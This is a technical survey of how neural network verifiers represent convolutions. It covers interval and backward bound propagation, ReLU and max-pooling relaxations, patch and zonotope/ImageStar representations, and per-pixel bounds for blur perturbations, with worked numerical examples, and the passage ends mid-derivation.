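# Encoding convolutions for neural network verification: linear relaxations and blur-type perturbation sets

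## Convolution, robustness and the verification problem

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to show that a neural network behaves as required on every input in a set, not only on those tested. The set is usually infinite. For an image classifier, it may contain every slightly altered version of one photograph, and the requirement is that the predicted class stays the same for all of them. A program that attempts such a proof is called a verifier, and the set of altered inputs is called the perturbation set.

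Convolution replaces each pixel of an image with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. Most image classifiers contain convolutional layers, so a verifier has to represent convolution inside the network. Blurring or sharpening a photograph is also a convolution, so a proof that covers blurred photographs has to represent convolution in the perturbation set too. *veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial case study of a wildfire detector, shows practical demand for such proofs. The changes the detector must withstand include a blur for which the manufacturer supplies a formula.

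### Convolution on an image

Take a grey-scale image as a matrix X of pixel values. The weights sit in a second, much smaller matrix K, the kernel, which is often 3×3 or 5×5. To get one output pixel, centre the kernel on the matching input pixel, multiply each kernel entry by the pixel under it, and add up the products:

(X ∗ K)[i, j] = Σ X[i + a, j + b] · K[a, b]

The sum runs over the offsets a and b from the kernel's centre. For a 3×3 kernel, each offset takes the values −1, 0 and 1. A colour image has three channels, and the same kernel passes over each one separately.

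*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (Duong, Le and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-row example, convolving (1, 2, 3, 4) with an "echo" kernel (1, 0, 0.5). The second output value is 1·1 + 0·2 + 0.5·3 = 2.5, and the whole output is (1, 2.5, 4, 3). Signal-processing textbooks often flip the kernel first, which would give (2, 3.5, 5, 1.5) here. Machine learning libraries leave out the flip. *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2024) follows the libraries' convention, as does the formula above.

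At the border, the kernel extends past the edge of the image, where there are no pixels. Skipping those positions shrinks a 32×32 image to 30×30 under a 3×3 kernel, so it no longer fits a network that expects 32×32. The problem is usually solved by padding, which adds a frame of extra pixels before convolving. With zero padding, these pixels are all 0. The echo example uses zero padding. Its first output value is 1·0 + 0·1 + 0.5·2 = 1, where the 0 in 1·0 is the padding value.

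Kernels for image effects are usually normalised, meaning that their entries sum to 1. In a region where every pixel has brightness c, the output is c times the sum of the entries, so a normalised kernel leaves the brightness unchanged, while the echo kernel, whose entries sum to 1.5, would raise it by half. With zero padding, this does not hold near the border. For example, averaging over 3×3 blocks in an image where every pixel is 9 still gives 9 in the interior, but 6 along the edges and 4 in the corners.

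Brückner and Lomuscio work from four basic kernels:

| | Identity | Box blur | Sharpen | Motion blur, 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0, 0, 0 | 1/9, 1/9, 1/9 | 0, −1/4, 0 | 0, 0, 1/3 |
| Middle row | 0, 1, 0 | 1/9, 1/9, 1/9 | −1/4, 2, −1/4 | 0, 1/3, 0 |
| Bottom row | 0, 0, 0 | 1/9, 1/9, 1/9 | 0, −1/4, 0 | 1/3, 0, 0 |
| Sum of entries | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The identity kernel returns the image unchanged. Box blur averages each pixel with its eight neighbours. Motion blur averages along a line, which is roughly what a camera records when it shakes in that direction during the exposure. Only sharpen has negative entries. It doubles a pixel and subtracts a quarter of each of the four nearest neighbours, which exaggerates differences and can push values out of the valid range. For example, a lone white pixel of value 1 on a black background becomes 2. All four kernels look the same after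 a half-turn, so it doesn't matter whether the convolution flips them.

Each term in the formula is a pixel times a kernel entry. The output is therefore linear in the image when the kernel is fixed, and linear in the kernel when the image is fixed, but not linear in both together.

### The verification problem

A feed-forward network is a function f that applies layers in sequence. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs plus constants, which is an affine map Wx + b, and then applies a nonlinear activation function to each sum. Each sum, together with its activation, is a neuron. Most verification work uses the ReLU (rectified linear unit) activation, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. A classifier's last layer gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

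Given a perturbation set I and a set O of acceptable outputs, the verification problem is to prove that

for all x in I, f(x) lies in O.

For a classifier, O is the set of score vectors in which the correct class scores higher than every other class. Verification therefore requires proving that the margin between the correct score and each other score is positive for every input in I. A positive lower bound on the smallest margin is enough to prove this, so the verifier does not need to compute that margin exactly.

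A query can end as verified (the property is proved), unsafe (the verifier has found a counterexample, an x in I whose output falls outside O) or timeout (no answer in the time allowed). Many papers write UNSAT for verified and SAT for unsafe because the tools pose the query as a search for a counterexample, and the property holds if that search is unsatisfiable.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as verified holds, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a description of the tool PyRAT as sound, because its output bounds always over-approximate the true outputs, and complete for ReLU networks, because it will eventually return true or false. An incomplete verifier may stop without a verdict because its bounds are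 too loose.

An unsound bound is much worse than a loose one, because it can lead to a false guarantee, while a loose bound can only leave the question unanswered. Scoring at the field's annual competition reflects this difference, with 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, 0 for no answer, and a 150-point penalty for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

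Soundness is hard to check in practice because a "verified" answer, unlike a claimed counterexample, provides no input on which to run the network. The 2026 contest therefore included SoundnessBench, a set of problems in which some specifications have hidden counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss, and another set built from logic formulas whose answers the proposer already knew. One entrant, SobolBox, infers "verified" from sampled outputs, and its developer calls those answers high-confidence but unsound. Rounding is also a problem, since most verification algorithms reason about real numbers while the network runs in floating-point arithmetic. The organisers fixed one software version as the reference and did not penalise output discrepancies of up to 0.0001. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) adds that verifiers which pass the whole problem to a general-purpose solver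 are also subject to that solver's shortcuts, some of which can break soundness.

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and the running time of complete verifiers can grow exponentially with the number of neurons they have to treat case by case. Even so, α,β-CROWN, the winner of the main track of the 2026 contest, settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances. But when the proposer of one benchmark ran the same tool on 60,000 robustness queries, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, 2,994 timed out, and the timeout rate reached 14.33% on the worst of the six networks.

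### Why pixel noise does not describe a blur

The standard perturbation set around an image x̄ lets each pixel change independently by at most a small amount ε. This set, called an l∞ ball, contains every image x with |x[i] − x̄[i]| ≤ ε for each pixel i. It is a special case of a pixel box, in which each pixel can take any value between its own lower and upper bounds.

Pixel boxes became standard because they are simple to write down, they cover many kinds of small disturbances, and most verifiers take their input as an interval for each pixel. Even MetaRoom, a contest benchmark about camera motion, is specified as a lower and an upper bound for every pixel. VNN-LIB, the contest's language for stating properties, did not support nonlinear operations until version 2.0, released in 2026.

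A blur does not fit this description. As Brückner and Lomuscio point out, each output pixel depends on its neighbours' original values, so the pixels change together. Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026), also distinguish convolutional changes, which are correlated across neighbouring pixels, from independent ones such as sensor noise. Their comparison lists α,β-CROWN and two other leading verifiers as able, by themselves, to handle only the independent kind.

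An ε-ball large enough to contain the blurred image would give a sound certificate for the blur if verification succeeded, but there is little hope of that. Consider a sharp vertical edge, black on the left and white on the right, under the 3×3 box blur. A black pixel next to the edge has three white pixels among the nine in its block, so the blur raises its value by a third of the full brightness range, and the ball needs ε = 85/255. The robustness queries behind the 60,000-query experiment above use values of ε between 1/255 and 8/255. A ball of radius 85/255 also contains the original image covered in heavy random speckle, along with a vast number of other pictures that no blur could produce, and the proof fails if the classifier mislabels any one of them.

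A small ball fails for the opposite reason. The blurred image lies far outside the ball of radius ε = 8/255, so proving robustness within that ball does not prove robustness to this blur.

### Bound propagation

Most leading verifiers are based on bound propagation, which starts with bounds on the input and computes bounds for each layer in turn until it reaches the output. The simplest version keeps one interval per neuron. To compute the lower bound of a weighted sum, it uses each input's lower bound where the weight is positive and its upper bound where the weight is negative. For the upper bound, it does the reverse.

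Interval bounds take little computation, but they don't track how neurons depend on one another. Let p and q each range over [0, 1], and let one layer compute s = p + q and d = p − q. Interval arithmetic correctly gives the range [0, 2] for s and [−1, 1] for d. If the next layer adds s and d, interval arithmetic gives [−1, 3], but the sum is 2p, which always lies in [0, 2].

The solution is to carry linear expressions in the input variables and substitute numbers only at the end. Substituting s = p + q and d = p − q into s + d gives 2p directly. Any number of consecutive affine layers can be handled exactly this way, because a composition of affine functions is affine. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes interval propagation as the fastest and least precise method, and contrasts it with DeepPoly and CROWN, which substitute linear bounds back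 towards the input.

The ReLU breaks the chain, because it is not affine. How much damage it does depends on the range [l, u] that its input x can take. If l ≥ 0, the output y equals x, and if u ≤ 0, the output is 0. Both are linear, so there is no error. The trouble is confined to unstable neurons, those with l < 0 < u. For these the verifier uses a linear relaxation, replacing the function with linear bounds that hold over the known range:

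- upper bound: y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)
- lower bounds: y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x

The upper line meets the ReLU at (l, 0) and (u, u). Since the ReLU is convex, a line between two points on its graph never lies below the graph between them. The lower bounds hold because max(0, x) is at least as large as each of its two arguments. The three lines enclose a triangle. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, note that this is the tightest convex relaxation possible for a single ReLU.

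Methods such as CROWN keep just one lower line per neuron so that they can propagate a single linear expression through the network. This can be any line y ≥ αx with α between 0 and 1, including y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats α as a parameter that the verifier can optimise.

For l = −2 and u = 4, the upper bound is y ≤ 2(x + 2)/3. At x = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows values up to 4/3. The triangle has area |l|·u/2 = 4. With y ≥ x as the only lower line the area grows to 6, and with y ≥ 0 alone it grows to 12. The width of the range matters more than the choice of lower line, since halving the range to [−1, 2] reduces the triangle's area from 4 to 1. A perturbation set that is too large therefore includes inputs that should not be there and also widens the ranges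 at the neurons, which loosens the relaxations for the inputs that should be there.

*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) stresses that the result is sound however loose it gets. Each pass takes time proportional to the number of weights, but relaxing neurons one at a time limits how tight the bounds can be. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds that any method of this kind could give. The smallest noise level at which a gradient-based attack succeeded was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the largest level those bounds could certify. Some of that gap may be due to the attack, since a better one might succeed at lower noise. Still, in their experiments the optimal relaxation was only slightly better than one that took much less computation.

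Complete verifiers get past this limit by splitting a hard problem into easier ones, which is called branch and bound. The 2026 contest gives a rough idea of how much this helps. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, ran an attack and then computed CROWN-style bounds without splitting, and it proved 544 properties. α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound to the same kind of bounds, proved 1,982. It also ran on a GPU while SuperSimple did not, so the difference cannot be attributed to splitting alone.

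### A running example

A three-pixel image is enough to compare ways of encoding a blur. The image is a single row, (0, 6, 0), with zero padding on both sides so that the output also has three pixels. The target kernel is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the one-row version of box blur. The strength z interpolates the kernel linearly from the identity (0, 1, 0) at z = 0 to the target at z = 1, and the perturbation set contains the images produced by every z from 0 to 1.

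The network's first layer has two ReLU neurons with no bias. One has weights (1, 1, 1), so its input is the total brightness of the row. The other has weights (1, −1, 1), so its input is the sum of the two outer pixels minus the middle one. On the unblurred image the inputs are 6 and −6, so the first neuron is active and the second outputs 0. A verifier must find the range of each input as z varies, and whether either neuron becomes unstable.

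## How verifiers represent a network's own convolutional layers

After training, the weights in a convolutional layer are fixed numbers, so the layer is an affine map and a verifier can represent it without error. The main difficulty is the size of the map's matrix, which can have hundreds of millions of entries, nearly all of them zero. The verifier introduces error only at the neighbouring layers that are not affine, mainly ReLU and max pooling.

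### The matrix of a convolution

Take a row of five pixels, x₁ to x₅, and a three-tap filter, which is a kernel with three entries (a, b, c). With zero padding, each output is a times the left neighbour, plus b times the pixel itself, plus c times the right neighbour. The matrix M in y = Mx is then:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | b | c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y₂ | a | b | c | 0 | 0 |
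| y₃ | 0 | a | b | c | 0 |
| y₄ | 0 | 0 | a | b | c |
| y₅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | a | b |

M is a banded matrix, with its non-zero entries on and next to the diagonal. Each row contains the same three numbers, shifted one place to the right of the row above, except that the padding removes a from the top row and c from the bottom row. Three numbers therefore determine all 25 entries. With a stride of 2, the kernel moves two pixels at a time, so only the rows for y₁, y₃ and y₅ remain.

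For a two-dimensional image, the verifier lists the pixels row by row in one vector. A 3×3 kernel covers three pixels in each of three neighbouring image rows, so each matrix row has three short runs of non-zero entries, one image width apart. This pattern repeats for every input channel. Average pooling, which replaces each block of pixels with its mean, has a matrix of the same type. For 2×2 blocks, it is a convolution with four weights of 1/4 and a stride of 2.

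*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) classes both convolutional and fully connected layers as affine, and DeepPoly handles affine layers exactly. Any looseness in the final bounds comes from elsewhere in the network, or from a verifier that keeps less information than the affine map provides. Interval propagation is the simplest such verifier.

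### Interval propagation

Suppose each pixel has a range with centre m and radius r, so that it can take any value from m − r to m + r. For a layer with kernel W and bias b, the output ranges are:

- centre: m ∗ W + b
- radius: r ∗ |W|

Here |W| is the kernel with every entry replaced by its absolute value. A pixel can change an output by at most its radius times the absolute value of its weight, and because the pixels vary independently, they can all reach this limit at once. The pass takes two ordinary convolutions and does not need the matrix. TorchLean, a neural network library for the proof assistant Lean, includes this interval pass for two-dimensional convolutions.

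Suppose the filter is (1, 2, −1), the row is (0, 0, 6, 0, 0), and each pixel can change by up to 1. The output centres are (0, −6, 12, 6, 0) and the radii are (3, 4, 4, 4, 3). The second output is always negative, and the third and fourth, with ranges [8, 16] and [2, 10], are always positive. Only the two outer outputs, each with range [−3, 3], give unstable neurons.

Each of these five ranges is exact on its own, but interval arithmetic loses precision in the next layer. Suppose a neuron there computes y₃ − y₄. Both values are always positive, so the ReLUs in between leave them unchanged. Interval arithmetic gives the range [8 − 10, 16 − 2] = [−2, 14], so the verifier has to treat the neuron as unstable. But y₃ and y₄ both depend on x₃ and x₄, so they can't reach those extremes at the same time.

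### Backward propagation and the transposed convolution

A backward pass starts from the expression y₃ − y₄ and substitutes the formula for each output:

y₃ − y₄ = (x₂ + 2x₃ − x₄) − (x₃ + 2x₄ − x₅) = x₂ + x₃ − 3x₄ + x₅

This equals 6 when every pixel is at the centre of its range, and the pixels can change it by at most 1 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 6. Its true range is therefore [0, 12], so the neuron is never negative and its ReLU needs no relaxation.

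In terms of the matrix, the verifier started with the coefficients λ = (0, 0, 1, −1, 0) on the outputs and multiplied them by the transpose of M to get the coefficients (0, 1, 1, −3, 1) on the pixels. The calculation has a simple local form. Pixel j contributes to three outputs: to its left neighbour with weight c, to its own position with weight b, and to its right neighbour with weight a. Its new coefficient is therefore

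c·λ[j − 1] + b·λ[j] + a·λ[j + 1].

To pass a linear bound backward through a convolutional layer, a verifier convolves the bound's coefficients λ with the reversed kernel, an operation known as a transposed convolution. If the layer has a stride of 2, the verifier first puts a zero between neighbouring coefficients. The layer's bias adds its value times the sum of the λs to the bound's constant term. Machine learning libraries already have fast code for this, because training uses the same operation to pass gradients back through a convolution.

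When a ReLU is unstable, the verifier replaces its output with one of the bounding lines. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line where the coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) showed that the bounds keep a convolutional form through these steps, back to the input image. However, each ReLU has its own range and therefore its own slope, so the coefficients differ at every position and a single shared kernel can't represent them. The verifier has to store a separate small block of coefficients, called a patch, for each neuron it is bounding.

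The verifier also has to do this for many neurons. The slope of a ReLU's bounding line depends on the range of its input, so the verifier needs good bounds on every hidden layer before it can bound the output. Müller and colleagues point out that this makes the method much more computationally demanding than ordinary backpropagation, which starts only from the last layer.

CROWN-IBP saves time by using interval bounds for the hidden layers and running a single backward pass from the output. Müller and colleagues compared it with their own verifier, GPUPoly, on a normally trained 88,000-neuron classifier of handwritten digits. With ε = 8/255, CROWN-IBP took 0.3 milliseconds per image and proved none of the 9,901 images robust. GPUPoly, which also runs backward passes from the hidden layers, took 266 milliseconds per image and proved 8,885 robust. The difference in images proved robust was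 much smaller on networks trained to be easy to verify. On one, CROWN-IBP proved 9,332 and GPUPoly 9,338.

### Dense matrices, kernels and patches

Consider a layer that takes a 32×32 image with 16 channels to another 32×32 image with 16 channels, using 3×3 kernels. Both sides have 32 · 32 · 16 = 16,384 neurons. With four bytes per number, there are three ways to store the weights or coefficients:

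| Representation | Numbers stored | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels, shared by all positions | 16 · 16 · 9 = 2,304 | 9 KiB |
| One 3×3×16 patch per output neuron | 16,384 · 144 = 2,359,296 | 9 MiB |
| Dense matrix | 16,384² = 268,435,456 | 1,024 MiB |

The kernels are enough to run the network, but computing backward bounds requires at least the patches, which take less than 1% of the memory of the dense matrix. A verifier that keeps separate coefficients for lower and upper bounds needs twice as much memory, whether it stores patches or the dense matrix. GPUPoly doubles the memory again by storing each coefficient as a small interval, which keeps its results sound under floating-point rounding.

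The saving shrinks as the bounds go further back. One output of a 3×3 convolution depends on a 3×3 area of the layer before, which depends on a 5×5 area of the layer before that. This area is the neuron's receptive field. Müller and colleagues give a rule for its width: if the field is w neurons wide at a layer's output, and the layer has filter width f and stride s, it is (w − 1)·s + f wide at the layer's input. If every layer is like the one above, the patches for all 16,384 neurons grow as follows:

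| Convolutions passed | Patch width | Memory for all patches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 MiB |
| 2 | 5 | 25 MiB |
| 5 | 11 | 121 MiB |
| 10 | 21 | 441 MiB |
| 15 | 31 | 961 MiB |
| 16 | 33 | 1,089 MiB |

After 16 layers, the patch is wider than the image and takes more memory than the dense matrix. The patch grows faster when layers have strides larger than 1. Going back through a layer with stride 2 widens it from 3 to 7, compared with 5 for stride 1. Class scores usually come from a fully connected layer, so their coefficients are dense from the start, but a classifier with ten classes has only ten scores.

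Computation time follows the same pattern. For an r×r input and m layers with n filters of size k×k, Boopathy and colleagues give CNN-Cert's running time as proportional to r²m⁶k⁴n³, compared with r⁶m²n³ for the equivalent fully connected network. CNN-Cert's advantage is therefore (r/(mk))⁴. For a 32×32 image and 3×3 kernels, that is about 51 with four layers and about 3 with eight, and there is no advantage with eleven. These figures ignore constant factors, so they show the trend rather than actual speedups.

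The measured gains were smaller. On five purely convolutional networks, CNN-Cert ran 3.4 to 10.5 times as fast as Fast-Lin, an earlier method that first converted the network into a fully connected one. When Boopathy and colleagues rewrote Fast-Lin to use sparse matrices, CNN-Cert was only 1.4 to 5.2 times as fast. Much of the original speedup therefore came from skipping zeros, which any sparse format allows. But a general sparse format suits GPUs poorly because it stores the position of every entry. Patches avoid this because each is a small dense block at a known position.

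GPUPoly used this property to verify much larger networks. According to Müller and colleagues, GPU implementations based on standard dense operations ran out of memory at about 170,000 neurons. GPUPoly analyzed a 34-layer network with 967,000 neurons in a median time of 34.5 milliseconds per image, proving 229 of 356 images robust at ε = 8/255. If the coefficients for a whole layer don't fit in memory, GPUPoly processes the neurons in batches.

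That headline time depends heavily on how the network was trained. GPUPoly first computes quick bounds, then stops working on any neuron those bounds show to be stable. On an 18-layer network trained to have tight provable bounds, the median time was 16.9 milliseconds. On the same architecture trained on adversarial examples, it was 397 seconds, even though ε was only 1/500. Both networks have 558,000 neurons, so the number of unstable neurons can matter far more than network size.

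Most GPU verifiers no longer use dense code for convolutional layers. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) introduced auto_LiRPA, a library that derives linear bounds automatically, much as machine learning libraries derive gradients. Its first versions were among the implementations that ran out of memory in GPUPoly's tests. According to its change log, auto_LiRPA added a memory-efficient GPU implementation of backward bounds for convolutional layers in October 2020, with a comparison script named patch_convolution.py, so the earlier memory failures don't show what the library can do today. The current documentation lists backward, forward, interval and mixed passes for general computation graphs, and the contest winner α,β-CROWN uses the library to compute its bounds.

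### Forward propagation with zonotopes and ImageStars

Another approach pushes a whole set of images forward through the network. A zonotope describes the set as

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, with each αᵢ between −1 and 1.

Here c is a central image and each vᵢ is a generator, an image showing how the pixels change together as αᵢ varies. Convolution is linear, so the verifier convolves c and each generator separately. It adds the bias only to c, because adding it to the generators as well would count it several times.

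In the five-pixel example, the generator for x₃ is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The filter (1, 2, −1) turns it into (0, −1, 2, 1, 0), which is the x₃ column of M. Once the verifier has done this for all five pixels, the generators encode how y₃ and y₄ vary together, and the range of y₃ − y₄ is again [0, 12]. Forward and backward passes give the same bounds for affine layers.

A backward pass needs a set of coefficients for every neuron it bounds, while a forward pass needs one image, called a generator, for every variable. A pixel box around a 32×32 colour image has 3,072 variables and so needs as many generators, and each unstable ReLU adds another. A set with one or two variables needs very few generators at the start, however large the image is.

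*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) extended this idea. An ImageStar can constrain its variables with any list of linear inequalities, instead of giving each variable its own interval. The convolution step stays the same and leaves the inequalities unchanged. At an unstable ReLU, the verifier adds a new variable with three inequalities that describe the full triangle. A zonotope can't represent a triangle, so it has to use a larger parallelogram.

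Finding a pixel's exact range now requires solving linear programs, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints. Tran and colleagues estimate that, at 0.01 seconds per program, this would take about 10 hours for every pixel of a single 224×224 layer with 32 channels. Their tool therefore uses rough ranges to rule out most pixels and solves linear programs only for the rest.

Tran and colleagues tested ImageStars on handwritten digits by letting the brightest pixels vary within a small range near black. In the hardest setting, this changed about 25 pixels per image. On a medium-sized network in that setting, ImageStars proved 88 of 100 images robust and DeepPoly proved 38. The zonotope method proved none in any setting, and took 93 seconds on one example that ImageStars finished in 0.74 seconds. Tran and colleagues wrote their own versions of both competing methods, so the timings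 are weaker evidence than the proof counts. GPUPoly later ran the DeepPoly analysis hundreds to tens of thousands of times faster than the original CPU version did.

ImageStars also worked on VGG16 and VGG19, two large image classifiers, but only with very small input sets. Each set had one variable, which moved the image in the direction of a known attack by at most 0.00002% of the attack's size. The convolutional and fully connected layers took little time. VGG19's 18 ReLU layers and five max pooling layers took nearly all of the running time. Tran and colleagues concluded that every method, including theirs, scales to large networks only when the input set is small.

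*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of the tool in which ImageStars first appeared. The tool still uses ImageStars, now as one case of a general template that also covers video and three-dimensional scans. For these inputs, the generators are whole volumes and the layers use three-dimensional convolutions. Another case, ModelStar, allows the weights of a convolutional layer to be uncertain.

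In the 2025 contest, Kaulen and colleagues ranked α,β-CROWN first, the zonotope-based tools PyRAT and CORA third and fourth, and the star-based tools NNV and nnenum fifth and sixth. The zonotope tools finished ahead of the star-based ones even though they approximate each ReLU more loosely, which suggests that splitting strategies, hardware and engineering matter at least as much as the choice of set. For example, PyRAT and CORA both split hard problems into smaller ones, while NNV ran its star-set methods only on a CPU.

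### Batch normalisation and residual connections

Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel. During training, the scaling depends on the other images in the batch. Afterwards, it uses a stored mean μ and variance σ², together with two learned numbers γ and β:

y = s(x − μ) + β, where s = γ/√(σ² + τ)

The tiny constant τ prevents division by zero. With μ and σ² fixed, the normalisation is an affine map. If the layer comes directly after a convolution with kernel W and bias b, the two combine into a single convolution with kernel sW and bias s(b − μ) + β. MMCV, a computer vision library, uses the same identity to save memory and computation. If the normalisation comes before a zero-padded convolution, the combined map is still affine, but its bias is different near the border because the padding pixels do not go through the normalisation.

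Although this step adds no error, networks with batch normalisation can be harder to certify. Boopathy and colleagues compared two four-layer networks for digits and certified an average ε of 0.0105 with batch normalisation and 0.0492 without it. The encoding is exact in both cases, so the difference must come from the trained weights. Part of the difference is a real loss of robustness, since attacks on the normalised network also succeeded at about half the distance needed for the other network.

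A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, giving x + F(x). Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds on this sum because it treats the two terms as independent. If x lies in [−1, 1] and F(x) = −x/2, it gives [−1.5, 1.5], while the true range is [−0.5, 0.5]. A backward pass avoids this problem by propagating the coefficients through both branches and adding the results where the branches meet, so x − x/2 becomes x/2. In patch form, the skip branch still has a 1×1 patch while the other may have a 5×5 one, so the verifier has to align their centres before adding them. A forward pass adds the two branches' generators variable by variable.

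### Max pooling

Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each block of pixels, usually 2×2. If one pixel's lower bound is at least as high as the upper bounds of all the others, the output always equals that pixel's value. Otherwise, the verifier has to relax a function of several variables, which is harder than relaxing a ReLU.

Results from CNN-Cert suggest that this relaxation can make certificates much looser. Boopathy and colleagues tested two versions of LeNet, a small classic network, with and without pooling. With pooling, the certified ε averaged 0.0120 and attacks succeeded at an average ε of 0.1705, about 14 times as large. Without pooling, the averages were 0.0273 and 0.1240, a factor of 4.5. The network without pooling had a certified ε more than twice as large, even though it was easier to attack. The two networks have different weights, so pooling may not account for the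 whole difference.

A verifier can treat max pooling exactly by splitting the input set. Tran and colleagues give an example in which the two largest pixels of a block are 4 + α and 3, with α between −2 and 2. The first pixel is the maximum when α ≥ −1 and the second when α ≤ −1, so one ImageStar becomes two. In the worst case, each 2×2 block multiplies the number of sets by four, and a single channel with a 16×16 output could produce 4²⁵⁶ sets. Practical tools therefore use linear bounds for most problems.

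Take a block where x₁ lies in [0, 4], x₂ lies in [2, 3], and the other two pixels never exceed 1. The largest value, y, is then between 2 and 4. Any single pixel gives a valid lower bound, and a common choice is the one with the highest midpoint, here y ≥ x₂. There are more options for the upper bound:

| Method | Upper bound on y | Value at the centre (2, 2.5) | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
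| Constant | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ti-Lin | x₁/2 + x₂ | 3.5 | 5 |
| Rewriting as a ReLU | 0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ + 1.2 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| MaxLin | x₁/4 + 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

Approximate ImageStars use the constant. *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation* (Xiao, Bai and colleagues, 2022) introduces Ti-Lin, which looks for the linear bounds that leave the smallest volume between the bound and the true function. The average of a linear function over a box is its value at the centre, so the best upper bound is the one that is lowest there.

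The ReLU version uses the identity max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Here x₁ − x₂ ranges over [−3, 2], and the usual upper line for a ReLU gives the bound in the table. *CAPM* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) breaks max pooling into a series of ReLUs in this way. In the paper's most favourable comparison, its method verified 98%, against 73% for DeepPoly and 8% for a zonotope method.

MaxLin, by Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, uses only the pixel with the highest upper bound, uᵢ, and the second-highest upper bound in the block, uⱼ. When no pixel is certain to win, the bound is

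y ≤ uⱼ + (xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − uⱼ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ).

In the example, it equals Ti-Lin's bound at the centre but never exceeds 4, the true maximum, while Ti-Lin's bound reaches 5. The difference matters because a verifier must bound the worst case over the whole set, not the average. Xiao, Ma and colleagues also proved that, when a ReLU with the standard upper line comes just before the pooling, no other linear upper bound gives a smaller volume for the two layers together.

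The experiments replaced only the max pooling bounds in existing verifiers and used ten test images per network. The largest gain was on a five-layer digit classifier, where the average certified ε was 0.0129 with CNN-Cert's original bounds, 0.0182 with Ti-Lin and 0.0271 with MaxLin, and MaxLin took no longer than the original bounds. Compared with 3DCertify, a slower method that searches through many candidate bounds, MaxLin gave a larger ε on ten of eleven networks, usually by less than 7%, and a slightly smaller ε on the eleventh. No linear bound is best for every network, because the result also depends on the weights in later layers.

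Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* that a newer version of Ti-Lin raises certified accuracy by up to 78.6% over earlier methods, in almost the same time as the fastest tool. Since 2021, auto_LiRPA has been able to optimise its max pooling bounds for each problem, as it does for ReLU.

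Better pooling bounds also help on larger images, but the certified changes are still tiny. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 64×64 colour images in 200 classes, the average certified ε was 0.00077 with CNN-Cert's original bounds, 0.00123 with Ti-Lin and 0.00128 with MaxLin, and each image took about three hours. With 256 brightness levels, even the best result is a change of only about a third of one level per pixel. A network is easier to verify if it uses average pooling or a convolution with a larger stride, since both shrink the image without relaxation.

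## Bounding each pixel separately under any averaging filter

A network's own convolutional layers apply a fixed kernel to a varying image, whereas blurring an input applies an unknown kernel to a known image. The simplest way to handle the unknown kernel is to leave it out of the encoding and give the verifier only a range for each pixel, wide enough to cover any blur of a given size.

Mziou-Sallami and Adjed used this approach in *Towards a Certification of Deep Image Classifiers against Convolutional Attacks* (2022). They were considering effects such as fog and snow, which mask some pixels and leave others unchanged. A kernel can imitate such an effect locally, but they saw no way to create a separate kernel for every pixel, so they gave each pixel an interval.

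### The neighbourhood minimum and maximum

For a k×k kernel with k odd, the neighbourhood of pixel (i, j) is the k×k block of pixels centred on it. The method computes two numbers per pixel:

- L[i, j] = the smallest value in the neighbourhood
- U[i, j] = the largest value in the neighbourhood

Positions outside the image don't count, which matters near the border if the blur uses zero padding. In a colour image, each channel gets its own minima and maxima. The result is a pixel box, so any verifier that accepts an interval per pixel can use it unchanged. Computing the box takes almost no time. For a 32×32 colour image and a 3×3 kernel, it requires reading 3,072 · 9 = 27,648 values.

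Unlike an ε-ball, this box varies in width with the local contrast of the image. In a region of uniform brightness, the minimum equals the maximum, so the pixels cannot change. Next to a sharp black-and-white edge, a pixel can take any value from black to white. A 3×3 box blur needs only a third of that range at a straight edge, and the rest is included to cover all the other kernels.

The bounds hold for every averaging kernel, meaning one whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1. Write x₁, …, xₙ for the values in a neighbourhood and w₁, …, wₙ for the kernel entries that multiply them. Every xᵢ is at least L and no wᵢ is negative, so

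w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ (w₁ + … + wₙ) · L = L.

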